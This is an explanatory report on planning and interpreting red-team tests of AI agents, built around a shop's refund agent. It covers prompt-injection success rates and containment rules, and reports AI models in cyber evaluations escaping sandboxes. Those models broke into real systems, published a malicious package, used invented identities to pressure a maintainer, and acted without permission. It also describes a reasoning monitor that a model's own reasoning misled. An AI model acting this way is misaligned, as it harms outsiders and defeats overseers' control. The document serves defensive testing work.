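Testing a model on its own takes few resources, and the developer can do it before any product exists. The results apply to some extent to every product that uses the model. But attacks that work on a model alone may fail against the finished product, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that testers who ignore the other components will miss weaknesses there. In one of their cases, the vulnerability in a video-processing AI application was an outdated piece of ordinary software, which no test of the model would have found.

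A tester might persuade the model alone to approve a £900 refund, although the payment service would reject the payment without a staff member's code. Testing only the model would also miss that the order record updates ten minutes late. The shop should therefore test the whole product, using a copy of the payment service that moves no real money. It could then repeat some attempts with one safeguard switched off at a time to find out which safeguards stopped them.

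Testers also need to find out what the agent can do before they attack it. Hired testers writing on Mondaq often find that an agent can do more than its product team intended, because a feature added for convenience lets it run arbitrary commands.

The most common sign of a poorly planned test is a vague description of the system. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) begins its list of questions for test planners with which version of the model is being tested, which safeguards it has, and what stage of its life cycle it is in. If a report names only the model, the shop can't know whether the result still applies after changing the agent's instructions.

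### Access

Testers with only black-box access can show what a fraudster could do, because he has the same access. For example, the testers described on Mondaq used only the chat interface open to any customer and gained complete control of the computing environment in which one agent ran.

However, the testers have a fortnight to find weaknesses that a fraudster can spend years looking for. Showing them the list of safeguards and the logs partly makes up for this and helps them interpret failed attempts. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, point out that outsiders often can't tell whether a filter, the model or the user interface stopped them. With logs, the shop's testers could see that the model had agreed to a wrong refund and that only the payment service had blocked it.

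The drawback of generous access is that some findings will depend on knowledge no customer has. Testers can deal with this by recording what they needed to know for each finding. Readers should be more suspicious when testers who had only a chat window and one afternoon report "no successful attacks."

### Time and money

Feffer and colleagues examined six published cases and found that two teams had tested for six to seven months before release, while crowdsourced testers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task. Some testers with little time kept returning to the same kind of failure because it was easy to produce. If nearly all findings are of one kind, the budget may have been too small, or the pay may have rewarded quantity.

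Dziemian and colleagues report that in the later Gray Swan competition, successful attacks kept rising roughly in line with attempts for every model, so a longer contest would probably have found more. Likewise, a business that stops testing after two weeks learns only about the attacks that can be found in that time.

Prize money for the 2025 competition totaled $171,800, or less than $3 per successful attack, but this excludes the cost of building the scenarios, running the models and judging the results. The shop should also set aside time for repairs and a retest. Microsoft repeatedly attacked and repaired its Phi-3 language models while preparing them, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a repair can introduce new risks.

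The plan must also define what counts as one attempt, so that no one can later choose the unit that makes the agent look safer. In the later competition, contestants could try an attack several times before submitting it for judging. Their 8,648 successes were 3.2 per cent of some 272,000 attempts but 12.8 per cent of about 68,000 submissions, a fourfold difference.

### The power to stop a release

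All six cases that Feffer and colleagues studied revealed problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. The developers may have fixed the important problems, but the public record often had too little detail for anyone to check. Feffer and colleagues also argue that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release because of conflicts of interest, while an external team might recommend it but usually lacks the power to enforce it.

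Microsoft's red team identifies risks and leaves them to the product teams, which have the resources to deal with them. This lets testers concentrate on attack, but it doesn't settle who can hold back a product when the two disagree. In the shop, the head of customer service understands the agent best, but she may also have promised the board a launch date. The outside tester has made no such promise but doesn't know what a delay would cost. The finance director is a better choice, since she will have to account for the losses. Before the test, she should write down which results would stop the launch, because anyone choosing a threshold afterwards will be under pressure to fit it to the results.

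Readers can check this decision by looking at dates and names. If the launch came before the report, or if the report lists a serious flaw as "accepted" without naming who accepted it, nobody had real power to stop the launch.

### Choosing the testers

| Testers | What speaks for them | What speaks against them |
|---|---|---|
| In-house staff | They know the product and can test every new version | They may share the designers' assumptions, and they depend on the employer |
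| Hired experts | They bring specialist skill and fresh eyes | The client chooses them, pays them and sets the scope |
| The public | Many people try many different things | Skill and effort vary widely, and the contest needs a sandbox, judges and prizes |
| Other AI systems | They can run hundreds of conversations and repeat them later | Their instructions limit what they look for, and the agent may notice the test |

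A large crowd doesn't guarantee equal attention to every risk. The 2025 competition rewarded the number of successes, speed and being first, which encourages people to look where success comes easily. Skill was also concentrated. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of attack that worked on several models and scenarios with small changes, and four of those families each came entirely from one contestant. Both contests hid the models' names. In the later one, the organisers also shuffled the names for each contestant, so that a model's fame wouldn't determine how often people attacked it.

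Public competitions suit model developers better than a single shop, but the shop can reuse their results. The organisers of the 2025 contest turned 4,700 of its attacks into a repeatable evaluation, and Dziemian and colleagues offer to run a later set of 2,679 attacks on request. Such sets become outdated quickly as models change. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from a participating developer, lists further rounds of the competition up to August 2026. It also describes a three-week bug bounty that pays outsiders for the flaws they report in agents set up as companies run them.

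AI systems have done part of this work for several years. Of the 104 research papers that Feffer and colleagues surveyed, 42 used AI models for it, typically to write test cases or to find errors in another model's output. In Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), a more recent open-source tool, an auditor model receives a short written instruction, creates a matching scenario and converses with the model under test. Another model then scores the transcript. Anthropic first applied it to 14 models with 111 instructions. The method works particularly well for testing unusual conditions, because the auditor can simulate a missing order record as easily as an angry customer.

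The amount of testing is modest compared with a public contest. *AuditBench* (2026) ran 106 scenarios three times each, for about 318 conversations per model, and kept the 50 that the scoring model rated most worrying. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) allowed the auditor up to 30 turns per audit. It dropped 32 of Petri's 181 standard instructions as unsuitable for the experiment, in some cases because they set off content filters. The shop should expect to discard some standard scenarios too, and will have to write its own about refunds.

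Automated auditors have their own weaknesses. A model that recognises an artificial scenario may behave better than it would in real use, so Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make scenarios more realistic, as well as 70 new scenarios. According to *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), the behaviour an auditor elicits can also depend on the background information it receives. A plan should therefore record the auditor's instructions and background information as carefully as a human tester's briefing. Independence was also a concern, because Anthropic developed Petri and has used it on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that the company passed the tool's development to a nonprofit organisation in May 2026.

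Bullwinkel and colleagues use automation to run more tests but rely on people for judgement. They find that language models score simple matters well, such as whether an answer contains hate speech, but are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine. Attacks on the shop's system are easier to score because the shop can often check whether money left the test account. It could hire testers to find new attacks, use an automated auditor to test unusual conditions, and have its own staff rerun the fixed set of attempts after each change. At least one tester should have worked on the refunds desk, because those staff know best how customers muddle their orders.

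### The charge of security theatre

Feffer and colleagues argue that red-teaming comes close to security theatre, which reassures people without protecting them, when companies and officials present it as an answer to every risk. They examined six cases: tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. The teams differed in who was on them, what they looked for, how long they had and what they published. Public examples of the harmful behaviour were available for only half of the cases, and complete costs for none. The research papers they surveyed varied in the same ways. The public therefore learns very little from a company's statement that it "red-teamed" its model.

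Feffer and colleagues criticise the claims that people base on red-teaming. Their evidence doesn't show that the tests were useless, since in every case red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They also worked from published material, and they acknowledge that companies may do more in private.

Some later work has partly addressed this. The organisers of the two Gray Swan competitions published the number of scenarios, attempts and successes, the prize money, and how they judged success, and Dziemian and colleagues explained where their attacker was unrealistically strong. Microsoft has published a common form for describing each finding, with the system, the actor, the methods, the weakness and the impact. Open-source auditing tools let others repeat a test. But these are individual teams' choices, and Bullwinkel and colleagues still listed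 the standardisation of methods and findings as an open question in 2025. Full disclosure is also hard to reconcile with safety. Dziemian and colleagues gave each developer the attacks on its own models and gave the whole set only to government institutes, which protects users but leaves the public unable to check the results.

Better reporting wouldn't answer the complaint about power, either. A shop could publish an exemplary account of its test and launch the agent anyway.

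### Permission to test and somewhere to report

Hired testers work under a contract, but an independent researcher who tests the same agent, or its underlying model, may lose their account or face a lawsuit. Longpre and colleagues explain that the leading AI companies' terms of service forbid bypassing safeguards or eliciting prohibited content, which a tester has to attempt. They knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research. In the one case they describe, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised existing work.

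The legal risk in the United States comes mainly from two statutes. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows companies to sue over unauthorised access to a computer, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows suits over bypassing technical protections. Longpre and colleagues note that security researchers have already been targeted under the first. They also give a less direct example from AI, in which OpenAI, defending itself against a copyright suit by the New York Times, alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

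How much research this deters is unknown. Longpre et al. rely on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, and they acknowledge that this leaves out people who gave up before they started. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, make the same case to policymakers and describe the threat of a ban as implicit.

They propose a safe harbour with a legal and a technical part. Under the legal part, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its published rules for reporting flaws. The company may not be the sole judge of good faith. Under the technical part, it promises not to penalise the researchers' accounts, and offers independent review of research proposals and a way to appeal suspensions. In return, researchers test only the systems the rules allow, avoid harming users, stop if they come across other people's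 data, report flaws promptly and usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days.

One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection depends on what someone did, which a court can examine afterwards. That works for lawsuits, but a company has to decide within minutes whether to suspend a suspicious account. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies vouch for researchers in advance, which would help academics more than it would help a customer who stumbles on a flaw. A company's promise of protection also can't prevent a criminal prosecution, although since 2022 the US Department of Justice has had a policy of not charging people for good-faith security research.

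OpenAI widened its safe harbour after reading a draft of the proposal. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties, announced a standard safe harbour for AI research that other companies can adopt. CyberScoop reports that it builds on the Justice Department's policy and on HackerOne's earlier terms for security research. It helps researchers only if the company they are testing has adopted it. Readers should check whom a "safe harbour" protects, because *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the term for reduced penalties for companies that find their own violations through an audit, disclose them promptly and correct them.

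A researcher who is safe from a lawsuit still needs somewhere to report the flaw. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems, consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and concluded that reporting "is not working at present". Many of the researchers they spoke to didn't know which channels existed. The forms ranged from 7 fields to 53, and only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. Most forms asked for the model's name but not its version or the product through which the researcher used it, although developers need those details to fix the flaw. Developers also showed little sign of passing reports on to competitors whose models might share the same flaw.

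Longpre and colleagues' own system for reporting flaws, FLARE-AI, has six required fields and can send one report to several developers, security agencies and incident databases at once. This would suit a flaw in the refund agent, since the shop, the model developer or both might be responsible. They improved the form after security researchers tried it on real flaws, but they haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

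The shop also needs the model developer's permission. Its testers will send hostile messages through its account with the developer, whose monitoring might flag them as real misuse. If the developer suspended the account, refunds would stop for every customer. Written consent and a separate test account would reduce that risk.

### A test plan for the refund agent

The shop could fit its decisions on one page. The numbers are illustrative, and a larger shop would want a longer test.

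| Decision | Plan |
|---|---|
| Question | Can anyone make the agent pay money the shop doesn't owe, refuse money it does owe, or reveal another customer's details? Which ways are missing from the shop's list? |
| Adversaries | A careless customer; a fraudster with an ordinary account; an outsider who can alter a courier's note; no adversary, but late or missing records |
| System | The whole product in a sandbox, with invented customers and a copy of the payment service. The shop records the model version, instructions, permissions and safeguards, and changes none of them during a round |
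| Access | Days 1 to 5: what a customer sees. Days 6 to 10: also the logs and the list of safeguards. Testers note what each finding required them to know |
| Testers | Two hired experts and one refunds clerk; an automated auditor running 40 scenarios three times each; in-house staff running 500 fixed attempts |
| Time | Ten working days to test, five to repair and three to retest |
| Attempt and success | One attempt is one conversation, from the first message to the agent's decision. The test ledger settles payments and refusals, and a member of staff reads the transcripts for disclosed details |
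| Limits | No real customers, real money or outside systems. Testers stop if the agent reaches anything beyond the sandbox or if real personal data appears, and telephone a named engineer at any hour |
| Permission | Written consent from the shop, the model developer and the payment company before day 1 |
| Power to stop | The finance director. She holds the launch if any method gets more than £200 without approval or works from several accounts, until a retest shows that the repair holds. She decides on every other flaw in writing |
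| Report | To the board within five working days: all attempts, hours and costs, every flaw with the name of the person who must fix it, and a list of what nobody tested. Flaws in the model also go to its developer |

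## Keeping a test from harming outsiders

The plan for the refund agent bars real customers, real money and outside systems. The shop loses little by this, because a copy of the payment service shows a wrong payment as clearly as the real one would. Isolation limits a test more when testers want to know whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, because real attackers download tools and look things up. Irregular, a security company that runs such tests for large AI developers, calls controlled internet access "at times critical" for a realistic result in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. These testers also switch off the classifiers that normally block help with attacks, so that they measure only the model.

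Testing a model with internet access and without safeguards gives a better measure of what it can do, but its errors can reach people who never agreed to take part. A sealed or simulated test protects them, though the model may then fail at something it could do with a connection, or behave differently because it detects the simulation.

### Sealed tests with an open connection

In the tests that Irregular ran for Anthropic, the model received a fictional scenario and had to break into another machine to retrieve hidden information, the "flag". The model was told that the environment was a simulation without internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the environment connected to the internet.

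Neither company noticed the breaches while the tests were running. Anthropic began to look only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that models under test had broken out of a sandbox and into Hugging Face. On 23 July it started reviewing 141,006 runs and stopped all cyber evaluations, and by the next day it had identified three incidents. In six of the runs, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, which belonged to three organisations. In one incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real website, and the model reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems during the hour or so it was online.

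The earliest of these incidents dated from April, about three months before anyone found it. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything either. In August, Anthropic found a set of transcripts that its first search had missed, which included a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as severe.

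Anthropic had previously monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it mostly reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling works badly for events this rare. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and a reviewer who read a random tenth of them would have had a 53 per cent chance of seeing none of the six. Irregular points out that the logs of a hacking exercise are full of suspicious activity by design, so ordinary monitoring tools flag much of what the model is supposed to do. The unwanted actions usually came late, often hundreds of turns into a run.

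Irregular's other customers had the same problem. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July, and OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that one of its models had exploited a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's name. According to the publication ComplexDiscovery, an incident that Meta disclosed also arose in an environment run by Irregular. Irregular, which doesn't name its customers, describes all the disclosures as one issue arising from a single evaluation scenario. But Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. If so, changing one fictional company's name would not have been enough, because the open connection affected other tests too.

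Irregular disabled the affected evaluation and reviewed its logs. It now plans to agree on each test's setup with the customer in more detail. It also wants to recheck fictional names before every run, since someone may register a matching domain at any time.

Anthropic had removed safeguards for testing. It later ran the classifiers from one of its released models on the first three incidents and found that they would have blocked all three. Anyone who switches off such safeguards needs containment strong enough to replace them.

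### An open test without a limit on its use

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test of seven models on two simulated networks, with the developers' cyber classifiers disabled. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. A sandbox separated them from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of it, but nothing comparable protected systems outside AISI.

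Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

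AISI's security team noticed the agent's behaviour on the morning of 28 July, when its general monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The behaviour had begun up to three days earlier and went unnoticed because nobody had built monitoring for the evaluation itself.

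In AISI's test, one run in 12 went out of bounds, compared with one in 23,500 at Anthropic, but the two rates measure different things. Anthropic counted break-ins across a large body of evaluations, while AISI counted any action beyond the permitted scope in a single exercise with open internet access. The rate also varied by model, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol going out of bounds in one of 35 runs and Anthropic's Mythos 5 in nine of 43. The runs were not independent, since later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

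AISI already knew about this kind of error, although it says that it did not anticipate the extent or severity. On 21 July, four days before the first of these actions, it had reported that every model it tested sometimes cheated in cyber evaluations. Its definition of cheating, given in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), includes any out-of-scope action taken to reach the goal. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it acknowledges that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

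Some commentators suspected a publicity stunt, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. GitHub, which hosted the software project, provided some outside evidence against that when it confirmed that some of the agents' actions violated its terms of service. It is harder to establish why the agents acted as they did, and both AISI and Anthropic have turned to METR, an independent evaluator, for a review.

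AISI now requires testers to justify internet access each time. It is adding finer network controls, monitoring that can block an action during a run, and checks that a task can be solved as intended. On 1 October it published an update on these security changes and the work that remains.

### What a simulation can measure

In September 2026, AISI reported on a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in which every outsider was simulated. It found that Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* adds that Astra created fake identities and sometimes asked for permission, then went ahead without it. This resembles what happened in July, but no real maintainer had to deal with it.

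OpenAI, by contrast, found Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take unauthorised or destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings. Both findings may be right, because a cyber test is very different from office work. A shop choosing a model to handle refunds should give more weight to tests that resemble that work. Anyone planning a cyber test of Astra should prepare for the behaviour AISI found.

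It is still hard to predict from AISI's result how models would behave on the real internet. Anthropic met this problem when it simulated the malicious-package incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models about 30 per cent. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. On the real internet, they might have stopped, or they might have wrongly concluded that it was simulated too. A simulation also can't show whether a real maintainer would have been fooled, because the maintainer's replies are simulated as well.

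Testers can still use a simulation to decide how much freedom to allow in the next test. A model that often attacks simulated outsiders shouldn't get an open connection just because it needs to download tools. Testers could copy those tools into the sandbox beforehand, or allow connections only to a short list of addresses. Either restriction would make the test less realistic, mainly for attacks that depend on searching the web or contacting people, which are also the attacks most likely to involve outsiders.

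### A containment checklist

After its incidents, Anthropic drew up rules for organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Together with the failures of that summer, these rules suggest five things to check before a test starts.

1. **A written boundary.** The agent's instructions state the targets, the permitted actions and the limits on network use. AISI's instructions named the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that they could not, but OpenAI notes that they didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. Anthropic wants limits phrased as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", because a claim that there is no internet can turn out to be false. Testers also confirm that the task can be solved within the boundary. In some of AISI's runs a faulty prompt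 led the agent to believe that it couldn't be, although agents went out of bounds in other runs too.

2. **Verified isolation.** By default the sandbox can reach only the model itself, and somebody checks this before every evaluation. Anthropic also asks testers to have the model try to escape, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.

3. **Live watching.** A monitor that has been given the boundary follows the agent's actions and network traffic as well as its reasoning. Reasoning alone can mislead it. When Anthropic tried out new monitors that read the chain of thought after a run, they missed the incident with the malicious package, because the model's reasoning convinced them that the environment was simulated. Its live blocking monitors caught this behaviour reliably.

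4. **A named person who can stop the run.** This person needs no permission from the client and has a deputy for the night, since the runs in Anthropic's incidents involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. The tester's schedule must also allow for a stop, which is difficult when, as at Irregular, results are typically due within 48 to 72 hours.

5. **A contact route to third parties.** The testers know in advance how to reach the model's developer, their other clients and the companies that host whatever an agent might touch. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, but three days later it still hadn't reached one of them. AISI stopped its runs on 28 July and told OpenAI on 3 August. Irregular recommends agreeing beforehand on how to share transcripts, which may contain confidential material.

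Isolation is the most important of the five, because the written boundary cannot block an agent by itself. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. But the agents that reached Hugging Face had started inside a sealed sandbox, so testers need the other four too.

Testers cannot rely on the agent to stop itself from attacking a real target. One of Anthropic's models stopped when it identified its target as real, but when researchers reran it from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most reruns.

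Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring tools are designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and to pause the work automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. But the malicious package was online for only about an hour, and half an hour would have been long enough for some systems to install it. A monitor should therefore block irreversible actions, such as publishing software or sending a message, before it alerts staff. When Anthropic's new classifier detects an attempt to escape or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human.

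The refund shop needs a lighter version of the same list. Its agent is unlikely to attack anyone, but it emails customers, and an invented customer's address may belong to a real person. The shop can use addresses at example.com, a domain reserved for such purposes, and block outgoing mail from the sandbox. It should also check that the copy of the payment service has no working connection to the bank. The plan already gives testers an engineer to call at any hour, and she needs the authority to end the test herself.

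### What a pause costs

Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July. Internal evaluations stopped only briefly. The company announced on 31 August that external ones had resumed, so the external pause lasted at most 39 days. Reuters quotes the company describing it as "several weeks".

During such a pause, a developer learns less about what its unreleased models can do, and therefore about the safeguards they need. In the tests reported in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used software that GPT-5.6 Sol had not identified. A pause can also delay safety work. When OpenAI tightened its security rules, a significant number of Astra workloads remained paused until OpenAI could move them to safer environments, starting with safety and alignment work.

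Anthropic was still right to stop testing broadly on 23 July, because it didn't yet know how many environments were open or whose systems its models had entered, and each further run might have added another victim. Once it understood the cause, it restarted internal evaluations first, with the new classifier and stronger isolation for high-risk sandboxes, and then external ones when testers had the new rules. Stopping only the tests known to be faulty would have saved time, but Anthropic's first search missed a whole set of transcripts from runs with internet access, so a narrower stop might have left some of those tests running.

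How much a pause in testing harms the public depends largely on whether the developer also delays its releases. If it stops testing but keeps to its launch date, it releases a model that it understands less well, and the pause may do more harm than good. Likewise, if the refund shop's engineer stops the test for three days, the finance director should delay the launch by at least three days, or the testers will have a reason not to report the next problem.

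## Reading the results of an adversarial test

Once the tests are over, the finance director has to decide whether the refund agent can go live. Suppose the report on her desk contains four results:

- the agent decided 3,000 ordinary requests in the sandbox without a single wrong refund;
- an instruction planted in a courier's note worked in 2 per cent of attempts;
- an automatic grader, a language model that reads transcripts, flagged 6 per cent of conversations for revealing another customer's details;
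- over all rounds the testers collected 400 failures and sorted them into types, and 12 of those types turned up only once.

She needs some arithmetic before she can use any of them.

### No failures found

A clean run of 3,000 tests doesn't mean that the agent never fails. Suppose it gets a share *p* of requests wrong. One test then comes out clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests all come out clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject any value of *p* that would produce such a clean run less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value that survives solves

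(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

This is the rule of three. For 3,000 clean tests it gives 0.1 per cent, or 10 wrong refunds in 10,000 daily decisions. The agent may well do better, but the test can't rule that rate out. To show that the agent meets the old staff's standard of one error in 500, the shop would need 1,500 clean tests.

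The 3 changes with the confidence required and the number of failures found. With no failures, it becomes 4.6 at 99 per cent confidence. At 95 per cent, it rises to 4.7 after one failure and 9.2 after four. The tester who succeeded in four of 500 attempts measured a rate of 0.8 per cent, but the true rate for those attacks could be as high as 1.8 per cent (9.2 divided by 500).

Drug regulators have the same problem when a trial finds no case of a side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how they use the rule of three, and notes that it also applies to subgroups. If only 60 of the 3,000 requests sent to the agent that confuses day and month contained dates in the American order, the clean result rules out only failure rates above 5 per cent for customers who write dates that way.

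When researchers report zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how many patients they studied and for how long, and how thoroughly they looked. An agent's testers should answer equivalent questions about their tests. If their checks catch only half of all wrong refunds, the upper bound on the rate of wrong refunds doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent.

The tests must also be independent, and they often aren't. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* found no harm from the varnish, but many children had received it several times, and a child who tolerates it once will probably tolerate it again. The paper therefore calculated the bound three times, treating repeated applications as unrelated, half correlated and fully correlated. The shop can do the same. Suppose its 3,000 tests were 300 scenarios run ten times each. If runs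 of the same scenario have correlation ρ, the 3,000 tests carry as much information as 3,000 / (1 + 9ρ) independent tests.

| Correlation between runs | Equivalent independent tests | Highest error rate not ruled out | Wrong refunds a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 545 | 0.55% | 55 |
| 1 | 300 | 1.00% | 100 |

A clean run can't reveal the correlation, because there are no failures to compare. The safest reading is to count scenarios instead of runs.

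The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that planted instructions succeeded in none of 129 scenarios when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a success rate as high as 2.3 per cent, or one scenario in 43, even if the scenarios were a random sample of what attackers will try. They were not a random sample, because people designed them. The result is good, but it is weak support for the headline's suggestion that the problem may be solved.

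### Repeated attempts

A success rate of 2 per cent describes one attempt, and a fraudster can make many. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, all of *k* independent attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

At 2 per cent and 50 attempts, this is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent.

Real attempts are not independent. A planted note that failed once will often fail again for the same reason. Suppose the agent always obeys the note on gift orders and never on others, and 2 per cent of orders are gifts. The average success rate is 2 per cent, but sending the same note about the same order 50 times doesn't raise it. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 would be 64 per cent. A reported rate of 2 per cent can therefore mean anything from a 2 to a 64 per cent chance of success after 50 identical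 attempts. A fraudster who learns from each refusal and changes his approach may do better than 64 per cent.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured the effect of repeated attempts in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025. CAISI tested an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in an open-source framework with simulated tools for office work, travel, messaging and banking. The testers planted instructions for five malicious tasks. The average success rate was 57 per cent with one attempt at each task and 80 per cent with 25 attempts at each.

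Anthropic now publishes similar figures in its system cards, the testing documents that accompany new models. Three sources report results for four models: The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat, and Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The last column of the table applies the formula for independent attempts to the single-attempt rate.

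| Model and source | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (CAISI) | 57% | 80% after 25 | Nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 | 38%, 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 using a graphical interface, no safeguards (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Schneier) | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
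| Claude Opus 5 (Schneier) | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

Every measured figure is below the prediction, as expected when some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. But each is also well above the single-attempt rate, and for Opus 5 it is ten times that rate. The rows come from different tests, so the fall from 57 to 0.2 per cent doesn't measure progress. Results also depend on the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, but in the graphical one, attackers succeeded 57.1 per cent of the time by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards on.

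People who repeat a result can easily leave out the number of attempts. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* covers a tracker run by Gray Swan, the company behind the attack competitions. The tracker gives the probability that at least one of 15 different attacks compromises a model, which ranged from 2.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3 per cent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* labels the same numbers only as "attack success rates". A reader who took 2.3 per cent for a single-attempt rate would expect a 29 per cent chance that at least one of 15 independent attempts succeeds.

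In a comparison of safety documents from spring 2026, VentureBeat found that only Anthropic reported results for repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no test of planted instructions for its Gemini 3 models.

An average can also mix trivial and serious failures. The five tasks in CAISI's study included sending a harmless email to a stranger and running a malicious program, and success rates differed widely between tasks. The finance director should therefore ask for separate rates for "revealed a first name" and "paid £900". She should also ask how many attempts the live system allows. If the shop blocks an account after three failed attempts, an attack that works 2 per cent of the time has about a 6 per cent chance of succeeding on each account, so she also needs to know how easily a fraudster can open another.

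### Errors in the automatic grader

The third result, 6 per cent of conversations flagged for revealing another customer's details, depends on the grader, which can miss real failures and flag harmless conversations. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags. Its specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it passes. If θ is the true failure rate, the grader flags

observed rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

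and solving for θ gives

θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade other models. With a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 97 per cent, the observed 6 per cent becomes

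(0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.87 ≈ 3.4%

In 1,000 conversations, about 34 would contain a real disclosure. The grader would flag 31 of those and 29 harmless ones, so nearly half of its 60 flags would be false alarms.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that whether the raw figure is too high or too low depends on how common failures are. This grader overstates the failure rate when the true rate is below about 23 per cent and understates it above that. Few companies would consider launching an agent that fails more than 23 per cent of the time, so the raw figure will usually be too high. With a grader that rarely raises false alarms but misses many failures, it would usually be too low.

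The correction depends on accurate estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which require people to label transcripts by hand. Suppose the 6 per cent came from 1,000 conversations, and staff had checked the grader on 100 real disclosures and 200 harmless conversations. The confidence interval that Lee and colleagues recommend would then run from 0 to 6.4 per cent. Checking 2,000 harmless conversations instead of 200 would narrow it to between 1.7 and 5.6 per cent. Checking more real disclosures would hardly help, because most conversations are harmless, so a small error in the estimated false-alarm rate affects many of them.

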